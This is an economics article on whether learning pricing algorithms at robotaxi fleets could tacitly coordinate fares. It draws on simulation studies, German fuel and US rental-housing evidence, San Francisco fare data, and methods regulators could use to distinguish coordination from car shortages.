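Fare software can respond to a price cut within minutes, and profit a few minutes from now is worth practically as much as profit now. Both facts favor coordination, especially if riders are slow to notice the cut. Koirala and Laine suggest that regulators look first at markets that adjust slowly to prices. In the market they studied, the drivers were slow to adjust, but the same reasoning applies to riders who always open the same app.

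Demand also rises and falls over the day. For firms that can serve any number of customers, undercutting is most tempting at busy times, because there are more customers to win and part of the price war that follows happens in quieter hours. A robotaxi fleet may have no free cars at busy times, so it couldn't carry the extra riders that lower fares would attract.

### When the cars are full

Suppose 600 people an hour want a ride at any fare up to $20, each ride costs $6 to provide, and riders choose the cheaper of two fleets. If both charge $20, each provides 300 rides and makes a profit of $4,200 an hour. A fleet that undercuts its rival can fill its spare cars. In a price war, it can still charge $20 to the riders its rival has no cars for.

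| Rides each fleet could give per hour | Hourly gain from a tiny undercut | Hourly gain from a $1 undercut | Hourly loss in a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0 | −$300 | $0 |
| 330 | $420 | $90 | $420 |
| 450 | $2,100 | $1,650 | $2,100 |
| 600 | $4,200 | $3,600 | $4,200 |

When each fleet has room for only 300 rides, neither can take the other's riders, and $20 is simply the fare that fills the cars. With a few spare cars, a fleet gains little by undercutting, but it also loses little from retaliation. For tiny undercuts, the two effects cancel out.

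If riders switch only to save at least a dollar, coordination is easier when fleets are nearly full. When each fleet has room for 330 rides, 13 minutes of price war cancel the gain from an hour of undercutting, compared with 51 minutes when each has room for 600. But nearly full fleets also gain the least from coordinating, since each would earn $3,780 an hour even in a price war. A rival can also delay retaliation, so a fleet that undercuts at the evening peak may face a price war the next afternoon, when the rival has idle cars.

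The closest experiment is *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, in which Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi had pairs of agents sell airline seats. Each seller had 8,800 seats to sell over 20 periods, or 440 per period, and any left unsold at the end were worthless. Customers chose between sellers much as in Calvano and colleagues' market. With unlimited seats, the Nash price would be 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. The limit of 440 seats per period raises the Nash price to 1.69, because a seller that charged less would attract customers it had no seats for. At about 365 seats per period, the Nash and monopoly prices are the same.

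The agents learned to coordinate despite the deadline, which in theory rules coordination out. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers should compete then. A threat to punish a price cut in the period before is therefore empty too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. The agents competed early in training, but prices then gradually rose. The profit index averaged 0.43 for PPO agents and 0.23 for DQN agents. The DQN agents raised prices together during each selling season and cut them near the end, when it was too late to retaliate. Longer seasons led to more coordination, and smaller stocks led to less.

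When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to undercut its rival, the rival retaliated only mildly. Over the season, the undercutting agent broke even and the rival lost 0.2 percent.

These indexes can understate how high prices were, because the scale starts from a Nash price that scarcity has already raised. The paper's demand formula implies that sellers at that price already earn about 70 percent of the possible increase from the Nash profit with unlimited seats to the monopoly profit. An index of 0.43 brings them to about 80 percent, so scarce seats raised profits much more than coordination did. Coordination should be easier for robotaxi fleets than for airlines, because a car is free again after each ride and the two fleets compete again the next day, with no final period.

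Deng and colleagues also limited capacity, and found profit indexes of about 0.34 for PPO and 0.3 for DQN. But each firm could serve everyone willing to pay the monopoly price, and customers whom the cheaper firm couldn't serve bought nothing instead of trying the other firm. So we can learn little from their results about full fleets.

Gu (2023), in *Can Dynamic Pricing Algorithm Facilitate Tacit Collusion*, reports nearly complete coordination between two airlines. Each had 50 seats and chose at ten points over 180 days whether to sell only $240 business tickets or also sell $80 leisure tickets. Together the airlines earned 96 to 98 percent of what a single airline could have earned with perfect knowledge of demand. Three airlines together earned about 95 percent.

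The design built in this coordination, because both airlines received the same reward and one neural network learned from both and made decisions for both. Neither had any reason to undercut the other. The airlines also had little to compete over, since ticket prices were fixed and about 130 customers wanted 100 seats. Airlines that each used a conventional seat-allocation rule still earned 89 to 95 percent. Gu's results are most relevant when several fleets hand their pricing to one supplier that maximizes their combined revenue.

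### Unequal fleets and loyal riders

A small fleet can sometimes undercut a large one without starting a price war. In the example with 600 riders, suppose one company serves all of them at $20. A newcomer with room for 30 rides an hour then charges $19. The large company loses $420 an hour. Matching the lower fare would cost it $600, so it earns more by keeping its fare at $20.

Smaller differences in capacity may not matter. When Friedrich and colleagues gave one seller 400 seats per period and the other 440, the PPO agents' index was 0.44, almost the same as with equal capacity.

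Unequal costs seem to matter more. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let firms choose among pre-trained agents and decide how quickly those agents kept learning. The firms' best choices could lead to high prices when their costs were equal, but coordination was much weaker when their costs differed. Calvano and colleagues had found that coordination survived unequal costs, but they gave both firms the same learning method and settings.

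Differences between the services can both help and hinder coordination. A rider who pays for a Waymo membership won't switch to Zoox to save 50 cents, so Zoox gains less by undercutting. But Waymo would also find it harder to punish Zoox by winning over Zoox's loyal riders. In *Surges and fleets, and whether your robotaxi ride will be cheap*, a post on his blog 4brad, Brad Templeton argues that a company short of cars might charge surge prices, while rivals with cars to spare would have no reason to. He thinks the outcome depends on how easily riders can compare companies.

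Good buses and trains should weaken coordination. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), simulated platforms coordinated less when customers had a better alternative. They coordinated more when more users on one side attracted more users on the other, as more drivers attract more riders. Robotaxi services have no drivers to attract, so that effect mostly disappears, although a larger fleet still shortens waits.

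### New competitors and human drivers

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a new company entering a city. They trained two Q-learning agents until prices were high, froze one, and set it against an untrained PPO or DQN agent. The frozen agent kept charging about 1.75 to 1.8, while the newcomer settled at about 1.6. The newcomer mostly earned more than it would have by sharing the monopoly profit, and the frozen agent's profits fell to around the Nash level. A real incumbent would update its software, so a newcomer's advantage probably wouldn't last as long. A robotaxi company also needs cars and permits before it can undercut anyone, which gives incumbents time to profit from high fares.

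Human drivers can respond much faster, because they already have cars. In the earlier off-peak example, with demand of 1,000 − 20p rides an hour at a fare of p dollars, two fleets that coordinated fully would charge $28, the monopoly fare. Now suppose human drivers start work once the fare passes $20 and supply 20 more rides an hour for each extra dollar. Above $20, the fleets are left with 1,400 − 40p rides an hour, and their best joint fare is $20.50. At that fare, human drivers supply only ten rides an hour, but riders pay $7.50 less per trip than they would without them.

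This works only if drivers can return quickly and their app's fares aren't coordinated with the robotaxis' fares. If cheap robotaxis push drivers out for several years, many will have sold their cars or found other work.

### When different pricing software meets

High prices can arise with only one learning agent. Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, put a Q-learning agent in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market against a rival that followed a fixed rule. The agent learned how the rival responded to each price, then chose the best price given those responses. All 1,000 runs of each case ended at the prices below. The Nash and monopoly prices are again 1.47 and 1.93.

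| Rival's rule | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's profit index | Rival's profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize immediate profit given the agent's last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Charge one step less than the agent's last price | 1.93 | 1.89 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Match the agent's last price, up to 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Charge the monopoly price if the agent just did, otherwise the Nash price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

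When a rival always undercut the learning agent, the price ended up close to the monopoly level. The agent gains little by keeping its price low, because the rival will be one step cheaper whatever the agent charges. A robotaxi company that always charged slightly less than Uber could have the same effect on a learning agent at Uber.

The firm that followed a pricing rule never earned less than the firm with the learning agent, so it may have little reason to upgrade. When Xu replaced the rule that undercuts by one step with a second learning agent, the profit index of the firm that switched fell by about 0.3. Replacing the rule that maximizes immediate profit raised both firms' prices, but the other firm got most of the benefit. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) also finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

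Robotaxi companies would probably train their agents in simulators, each against copies of itself, before the agents faced each other. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning agents that had learned to charge high prices together. When agents from separate training runs were paired, prices fell to about the Nash level and stayed there as long as learning was off. A later re-pairing test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had a similar result. Luo and colleagues found that such pairs could earn less than they would by competing.

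Fleets trained this way would therefore most likely compete at first. Engineers often run many simulated episodes in parallel to save time, which could make competition even more likely. When Friedrich and colleagues did this on a very large scale, their PPO agents learned to compete and never stopped. They suggest that so many varied episodes make it hard for an agent to work out its rival's policy.

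Prices could rise later if the agents kept learning, though Eschenbaum and colleagues think this would take too long in a real market. They see more danger in companies designing their agents alike. When agents could see only their own last price, prices stayed high with new partners in some versions of the market, because the agents had learned simpler patterns. Companies could arrive at similar designs without discussing fares, by following industry practice or buying from the same supplier.

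Agents that run similar software don't always coordinate. Deng and colleagues' identical PPO agents, for example, priced close to the Nash level in the standard market. But Luo and colleagues show that firms might choose agents that do coordinate. For every learning method they tested, including Q-learning and language models, at least one set of choices led to high prices and gave neither firm a reason to choose differently. With Q-learning, coordination was weaker when the firms interacted for less time or the agents started with pessimistic estimates of future profit.

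### Whether drivers kept platforms from coordinating

Platforms with drivers can compete on pay as well as fares. If two apps keep fares high and pay low, either one can raise pay, attract the other's drivers and use them to serve more riders. In Koirala and Laine's study, drivers who switched quickly between platforms forced them to compete in this way. A robotaxi can't leave for a better-paying app, so removing drivers could make coordination easier. Fleets' costs might also become more alike, which would help coordination if Luo and colleagues are right about the effect of equal costs.

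Koirala and Laine's experiment is the closest test of this argument, but they only varied how quickly drivers switched and never removed drivers altogether. Slow-switching drivers did little to hold profits down, and the New York drivers Rosaia studied were rarely available on two apps at once, so drivers may already have been a fairly weak check on profits. The argument's premise about costs is a guess, and Waymo, Tesla and Zoox use quite different vehicles.

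Idle cars could make coordination harder. Platform Aeronaut's *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, by Thomas Reiner, argues that the most profitable fleet is slightly smaller than peak demand requires. A company that followed this advice would have many idle cars for much of the day. Human drivers go home when fares fall, but robotaxis stay, so "oversupply persists and price becomes the only clearing mechanism", in Reiner's words, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Fog of AV Economics*.

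An operator without drivers also keeps more of each fare. In the example with 600 riders and plenty of cars, a driverless fleet gains $3,600 an hour by undercutting by $1. A platform that pays drivers $15 a ride gains only $900, and would first have to find twice as many drivers. The platform loses less in a price war, $1,500 an hour compared with the fleet's $4,200, but 36 minutes of price war would still wipe out its gain from an hour of undercutting. For the fleet, it would take 51 minutes.

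But the same idle cars allow a rival to retaliate, which Reiner's argument leaves out. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* shows fleets cutting fares to keep expensive cars busy, but its model assumes that they compete. The closest test with learning agents is a simulation by Toft and colleagues. The largest fleets in it cut fares at their own expense, but they risked little retaliation because every evening started afresh.

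New companies may also cut fares to gain riders, as Zoox has done by offering free rides. The experiments above don't test this, because every agent in them aims for profit rather than market share. Companies have less reason to cut fares to gain market share once they stop expanding, and by then human drivers may have left the business. Coordination could therefore be hard while fleets are growing and become easier later.

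## Evidence from fuel, rental housing and robotaxi fares

Nearly all the high prices in the last two sections came from simulations. Economists have also studied real markets by checking whether prices rise when companies start using pricing software. This is difficult because companies rarely disclose when they adopted the software, how it works or whether it learns.

### German filling stations

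The best-known field study covers German gasoline. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tested whether profit margins rose at filling stations that adopted pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had unusually good price records, which they describe in a January 2021 draft. Since August 2013, every German station has had to report each price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the prices with apps and navigation systems. A station's software can use the same records to track every competitor.

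Nobody publishes a list of stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its price reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

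Assad and colleagues relied on differences in adoption between brands, because simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. A station might buy software when it gets a better manager or when its local market is changing. If many of a brand's stations adopted software, headquarters had probably encouraged it or helped pay for it, whatever was happening at any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate could be wrong if headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

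Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations that had competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 percent compared with areas where no station adopted. This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasts. Such forecasts could raise margins without weakening competition, but they should also help a station that has no competitors or whose only rival still sets prices the old way.

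The 2021 draft gives more detail on areas with two stations, although it used only three measures and classified more stations as adopters. When both stations adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per liter, or 38 percent. That increase was only a few percent of the pump price. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, with no comparable change in their response to price increases. Assad and colleagues conclude that the software learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

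The adopters' fast responses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used fast responses to identify adopters. The difference between price cuts and price increases is more informative, and so is the delay of a year.

The delay fits a learning process, but probably not the one in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes about 3,650 changes in a year, while their simulated agents needed 850,000 periods to settle. Clark and Ershov say the commercial software first trains on past records, which would save time. Station owners may also have adjusted the software's settings during the year.

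We also don't know whether competing stations used the same product. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted fuel-pricing software from a2i Systems. If two neighboring stations both used it, their margins could have risen because of how a2i designed the software, even if two separate agents never learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software to find out.

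### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Pricing software that reacts quickly to rivals can raise prices even if it never learns. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online stores that use technology to change prices often and respond to competitors automatically. Their 2021 draft describes hourly price data for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

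Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the slower firm anticipates the faster firm's response. It works for ride fares too. Take the two fleets from the earlier example, each with rides per hour of

192 − 10 × own fare + 4 × rival's fare.

If both set fares at the same time, they charge $12. If instead one company changes its fares weekly and the other every few minutes, the fast company does best by charging $9.60 plus a fifth of the slow company's fare. The slow company knows that if it cuts its fare, the fast one will cut too, so it gains less from cutting. It does best at $12.52, and the fast company then charges $12.10. The fast company earns more than the slow one, and both fares are above the $12 Nash fare even though neither company threatens or punishes the other.

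Brown and MacKay's model predicts a small effect for the five retailers, with differences in pricing technology raising average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. These estimates depend on the model, and the slower stores may also charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers. The study shows that fast repricing and high prices can occur together without collusion, but it doesn't test learning agents.

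When every firm's software responds to its rivals' prices, the effect can be much larger. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules that move a firm's price in proportion to its rival's can support prices as high as the monopoly level. They suggest that either such rules or collusion could explain why German margins rose only where both stations had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues found that stations immediately matched price cuts, which fits both explanations.

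### Rents set with shared software

Research on American apartments has a clear advantage over the German study because the economists knew which software each landlord used. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected this information by hand from old industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media profiles. They combined it with annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Until 2017, almost all the buildings that used such software had either RealPage's YieldStar or its competitor LRO, which RealPage then bought.

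Calder-Wang and Kim compare two ways software could change rents. It could help each landlord respond to the market faster, or it could recommend the rents that maximize the joint profit of all the landlords using it. In a downturn, a responsive landlord cuts rents, but a coordinated group would keep them up.

| | If software makes rents more responsive | If software coordinates rents | What Calder-Wang and Kim found |
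|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents in a downturn, compared with other buildings | Lower | Higher or the same | Lower in 2008–2010 |
| Users' rents in a recovery, compared with other buildings | Higher | Higher or the same | Higher in 2014–2016 |
| Users' rents and occupancy where more neighbors use the same software | Move in the same direction | Rents higher, occupancy lower | Rents higher, occupancy lower |

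The downturn is good evidence that the software made rents more responsive, while the recovery is consistent with either responsive pricing or coordination. The effect of having more neighbors on the same software suggests coordination. But costs that rose for many users at once could produce the same pattern, as Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge.

They therefore ran a more direct test, using a model of how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. The model shows how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent, and where those tenants would go. From this, the economists could calculate the markup a landlord would charge to maximize its own profit, and the higher markup it would charge to maximize the joint profit of everyone using the same software. These are the cases k = 0 and k = 1 from the first section.

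If an apartment rents for $1,500, a landlord's markup of $300 implies a cost of $1,200, and a markup of $325 implies a cost of $1,175. Nobody outside the company can see the true cost, but it shouldn't depend on things that affect only markups, such as how many close competitors the building has. If the calculated costs vary with such things, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

Before RealPage bought LRO, this test favored the hypothesis that users of the same product priced to maximize their joint profit over the hypothesis that each maximized its own. It found no statistically significant sign of coordination between YieldStar users and LRO users. The result for the combined company after the purchase was also not significant, perhaps because RealPage had not yet merged the two systems.

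Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to each apartment's rent in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the software, which would make the total $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim put it at about $1.5 billion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, gave a much higher estimate of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis*.

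A low number would not be surprising, because apartment buildings are usually almost full, like a robotaxi fleet at rush hour. The previous section's example showed that sellers with little spare capacity have little to gain by coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" only to mean that rents fit joint profit maximization. They write that they "do not detect the 'act' of coordination", and they had no access to the software. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues consider another explanation in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). Landlords who pool their data may change their rents because each knows more about the market, even if they still compete.

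The rental findings are therefore weak evidence about whether separate agents learn to coordinate. The rental market is more like a city where several fleets buy their pricing from one supplier. Waymo and Tesla, if each uses its own software, are more like two neighboring buildings where one uses YieldStar and the other uses LRO, and the test found no evidence of coordination in that case.

### Robotaxi fares in San Francisco

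The public evidence on robotaxis consists mostly of fare quotes. Obi, an app that compares prices across ride services, has published two studies of San Francisco. For the first, Obi collected nearly 90,000 quotes between March 25 and April 25, 2025, and compared requests for the same routes at the same times (CleanTechnica, 2025). For the second, it simulated more than 94,000 ride requests across the Bay Area between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026 (Traders Union, *Robotaxi vs Uber*). The winter waiting times below come from the newsletter The Rideshare Guy.

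| | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Change | Average wait, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −3.6% | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 | – | 15.3 minutes |

In spring 2025, a Waymo cost 31 percent more than an Uber and 41 percent more than a Lyft. By winter, the differences had shrunk to 13 and 27 percent, mostly because Uber and Lyft fares rose. The gap between Waymo and Uber narrowed by $2.63, of which $1.89 came from Uber's higher fares. The trade publication TaxiPoint suggests that Waymo may be changing its long-term pricing strategy as competition increases, though its own fares fell by only 74 cents. The winter study ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, so holiday travel may have affected the comparison.

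Tesla charged about half as much as Lyft, but its Bay Area cars still had a person on board. Obi (2026) reports that Tesla's fares rarely exceeded $10, which leaves little room for surges at busy times. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) attributes Tesla's long waits to its much smaller fleet. If each car gave two rides an hour, it would bring in about $16, probably less than the wage of the employee inside it. We can't infer from these fares what Tesla would charge for a driverless ride.

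Tesla's flat, low fares also don't fit Brown and MacKay's explanation, in which the company that changes prices less often should charge more. They assume both companies want immediate profit, but Tesla may have cared more about gaining customers or test miles.

The winter study also shows how closely a robotaxi operator could track its rivals' fares, since Obi made about 2,600 requests a day.

### Memberships, free rides and Waymos booked through Uber

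Riders don't always pay the fare they are quoted. Waymo (2026) says its priority membership, which started in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, also gives members 10 percent of each fare back as credit, and more at busy times. Members can cancel up to five rides a month for free. The membership costs $29.99 a month, so a member gets the fee back after spending about $300, or 15 rides at Waymo's average winter fare in San Francisco.

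Selling priority makes sense only if riders sometimes have to wait, so the program is some evidence that Waymo is short of cars. The extra credit at busy times is harder to explain as rationing, because it gives a larger discount when cars are scarce. Waymo apparently also wants to keep its most frequent riders from switching to another app. Nonmembers pay the full surge fare and wait behind members.

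Zoox's rides in San Francisco may not stay free. According to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026), a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber.

Obi's studies don't cover Austin or Atlanta, where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called that arrangement a "crapshoot" because riders can't be sure of getting a Waymo. If riders don't know whether a driverless car will come, Uber can hardly charge extra for one. Waymo's San Francisco fares may therefore be a poor guide to what people pay for the same cars in Austin and Atlanta.

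### Human drivers' fares and pay

Robotaxis may also affect people who never ride in one, by changing fares and wages on other apps. Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings, compared five cities that have robotaxis with the rest of the country. It found that by the end of 2025, drivers in those cities were completing 5.32 percent fewer trips an hour than before, compared with a fall of 2.56 percent nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026).

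Reports on drivers' pay are mixed. In *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, Tidmarsh (2026) reports from Gridwise data that Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. In *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, Landymore (2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay. However, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* shows that San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier.

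The San Francisco increase came out of the platforms' share. The median fare there stayed at $16.95, while the median amount the platform kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Across the five cities, average combined bonuses and incentives rose from $0.91 to $1.61 a trip. The labor-side constraint could explain this, because if each driver gets fewer trips an hour, a platform has to pay more per trip to keep its drivers from leaving.

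But the changes don't closely follow the spread of robotaxis. The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis had 15 percent of ride bookings by value in both San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Yet the share of the fare that platforms kept fell by 46 percent in San Francisco, 13 percent in Phoenix and only 3 percent in Los Angeles. Something besides robotaxis must account for much of that difference, and Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes.

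It's also hard to tell whether robotaxis have made human-driven rides cheaper. Gridwise's median San Francisco fare did not change in two years, while Obi's average Uber quote rose 12 percent in about eight months. Both can be right, because Gridwise's figure depends on which trips people took, and Obi's comes from simulated requests. Uber's average national price rose 8.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*, partly because more riders chose premium services. So Uber's San Francisco fares might have risen even without Waymo.

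### Why a Waymo costs more than an Uber

A shortage of cars could explain at least part of Waymo's higher fare. Between Obi's two studies, the fleet grew from 800 cars to more than 1,000 and the average fare fell slightly, as expected if a shortage had been keeping it high. The fall was small for such a large increase in cars, but demand may also have grown. If the shortage were the whole explanation, the extra cost should disappear in quiet hours, when Waymo has cars to spare, but an average over all hours can't show whether this happens.

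Riders may also prefer a car without a driver. CleanTechnica suggests that many value the peace and quiet. They also don't have to tip, and a $2.22 tip to an Uber driver would have closed the winter price gap between Uber and Waymo. If people are paying for novelty, the gap should shrink as they get used to driverless cars. It did shrink, but mostly because Uber became more expensive.

A lasting preference for driverless cars would give Waymo market power, even with 15 percent of bookings. Most riders could easily take an Uber, but someone who specifically wants a driverless car may have only one or two companies to choose from. Waymo can charge that person more than its costs without any help from a rival.

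Fares may also reflect how much investors are willing to spend on growth. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, according to Quartz, and can afford to lose money on rides for a long time. Its higher fares don't rule out a subsidy, because a ride may still cost Waymo more than the rider pays. A subsidy is by far the most likely explanation for Tesla's winter fares and Zoox's free rides.

Some fares may come from simple or unfinished pricing software. Tesla's early flat fares in Austin, for example, were a poor guide to its later pricing policy. Obi's quotes don't show whether a person, a fixed formula or a learning agent set each fare, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered fares.

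Coordination is the least likely explanation for the San Francisco figures. Waymo's average fare fell while Uber's and Lyft's rose, and Tesla charged roughly half as much as any of them. Waymo was the only driverless service in Obi's comparison, so there was no second robotaxi fleet in it for Waymo to coordinate with. Waymo and Uber could in principle coordinate, and their fares did move closer together, but fares can converge for many other reasons, including similar costs and ordinary competition.

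Nothing in this public record shows robotaxi operators coordinating their fares, but that is only mildly reassuring because the record is thin and the conditions for coordination have hardly existed yet. In Germany, margins took about a year to rise after both fuel stations had adopted pricing software. Those stations were already established businesses seeking profit, whereas some robotaxi companies are still subsidizing rides to grow. When their fares rise, it may be hard to tell at first whether a company is covering its costs, using its market power or following a rival.

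Fares could also fall as companies build more cars and need fewer staff to support them. The San Francisco averages come from a period when Waymo had about 1,000 cars there and Tesla still employed drivers, so they are a poor basis for predicting future fares.

Austin and Atlanta may eventually provide better evidence. Waymo plans to start selling rides there through its own app in 2028. If somebody starts recording fares before then, economists could compare fares for similar cars on the same streets before and after the two companies become direct competitors.

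## Whether an overseer can tell coordination from scarcity

When a concert ends, thousands of people request rides at once, and every fleet near the arena raises its fares within minutes. The fares rise together, much as a cartel's might, but they would do so even if no fleet could see the others' fares, because all of them are responding to the same crowd.

Suppose that in the hour after a concert, 1,080 − 20p people want a ride at a fare of p dollars. Each ride costs $6 to provide, and two fleets of equal size both charge $30, so they provide 480 rides in total. If they have just enough cars for 480 rides, $30 is the fare that matches requests to cars. If they have enough cars for 800 rides, they could fill every car at $14, and $30 is the fare that a single owner of both fleets would choose to maximize profit. The two cases have the same fares and number of rides, and differ only in the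 number of idle cars.

An overseer, such as a competition authority or a state transport regulator, may want to know whether those fares are above the competitive (Nash) level, whether the fleets' reactions to each other keep them there, and whether anyone intended it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Fares can stay above the competitive level without any such reactions, for example if neither agent ever tried a profitable price cut. Managers could also secretly agree on a fare that a shortage of cars would have produced anyway, in which case the fares wouldn't reveal the agreement.

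### Price screens

Economists use price screens, which are statistical checks on prices, to pick out markets that deserve a closer look. For ride fares, a screen needs only the time, place and fare of each ride, which an outsider can collect from the apps.

The simplest way to screen for coordination is to check whether fares move in parallel. Suppose changes in demand move two fleets' hourly fares together, with a standard deviation of $5, and each fleet's own circumstances add separate variation with a standard deviation of $2. The correlation between the fares is then 25 ÷ 29, or 0.86, although neither fleet reacts to the other. If an overseer adjusts for the hour, the weather and known events, and this removes 90 percent of the variance due to demand, the correlation falls to 2.5 ÷ 6.5, or 0.38. That still looks suspicious, but it comes from changes in demand that the companies can see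 and the overseer can't, such as how many people have just opened the app.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) also argue, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid prices from moving together. They give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that weeknights are busier than weekends.

Another screen flags prices that hardly move. Human cartels often hold prices steady because every change needs a new agreement and can look like cheating. Pricing agents can change fares without a new agreement. In the simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, where demand never changed, about 60 percent of pairs settled on constant prices and the rest repeated a cycle. But two fleets that coordinated in a real city would still charge more after a concert. Fares can also be rigid without any sign of coordination, as Tesla's early flat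 fares in Austin were.

Structural breaks, meaning sudden and lasting changes in how prices behave, are more promising. The German fuel study used them to date the adoption of pricing software and compared margins before and after. An overseer who knew when each fleet changed its software could make a similar comparison between cities. But robotaxi companies keep adding cars, neighborhoods and airports, and any of these can shift fares. There would also be no break to find if two agents coordinated from their first day in a city.

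*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, suggests looking for prices that stay above the Nash level and for margins that rise with market concentration. It warns that these tests need data on the whole market and may not show which agent is responsible. For robotaxis, the Nash fare also depends on how many cars are free, which an overseer can't determine from fares alone.

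### Idle cars and refused requests

An overseer who could see the cars would learn much more from the concert. The fleets had room for 800 rides but gave only 480. A shortage of cars can't explain why 40 percent of their capacity went unused while people who would have paid more than $14 found another way home.

Fares can rise above the level that scarcity explains even without coordination. Suppose each fleet can give 400 rides, and riders prefer whichever is cheaper. If the cheaper fleet has filled all its cars, the other has 680 − 20p riders left at a fare of p dollars, assuming that the people who value a ride most got the cheaper cars. Its best fare is $20, even though that leaves some of its cars idle. Two competing fleets would charge fares that vary between about $16 and $20. So $14 of the $30 fare is needed to match riders to cars, and up to $6 more could be ordinary market power.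 The other $10 is hard to explain if each fleet was setting its best fare given the other's.

This calculation depends on knowing how many people would ride at each fare, which the companies can estimate far better than an overseer. It also counts every free car as spare. Some cars have to stay free to keep pick-up times short, and others are charging, being cleaned or sitting 20 minutes away in traffic. An operator could also hide spare cars by sending them to the depot.

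An overseer can use refused requests to help interpret idle cars. When a fleet turns away many riders because all its cars are busy, as in the San Francisco simulation, this suggests that its fare is too low, not too high. If it refuses riders while suitable cars are free nearby, it looks more like the company is holding back supply, unless it had promised those cars to someone else.

An unplanned loss of cars can help an overseer tell coordination from scarcity without a full estimate of demand. Suppose a software fault takes a tenth of the cars off the road on a night like the concert night. If every car had been busy, the fare would have to rise or some riders would go without, but if 40 percent of capacity had been idle, the remaining cars could carry the same riders at the same fare.

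None of this would catch companies that coordinated by owning too few cars. In the earlier example of two competing fleets, an agreement to buy 120 cars each instead of 160 would have produced the monopoly fare at the peak with every car full. An overseer checking that night would find a real shortage. To show that the companies had created it, the overseer would need to know what an extra car would cost and earn, and rule out innocent reasons for a small fleet.

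### What a fleet could have earned

An overseer can also estimate how much more a fleet would have earned by charging different fares if its rival's fares had stayed the same. Researchers call this shortfall regret, and Hartline, Long and Zhang propose that regulators audit it. They reason that a seller charging close to the best price, given what everyone else charges, is competing, while one that keeps passing up profitable price cuts is either coordinating with its rival or making a mistake.

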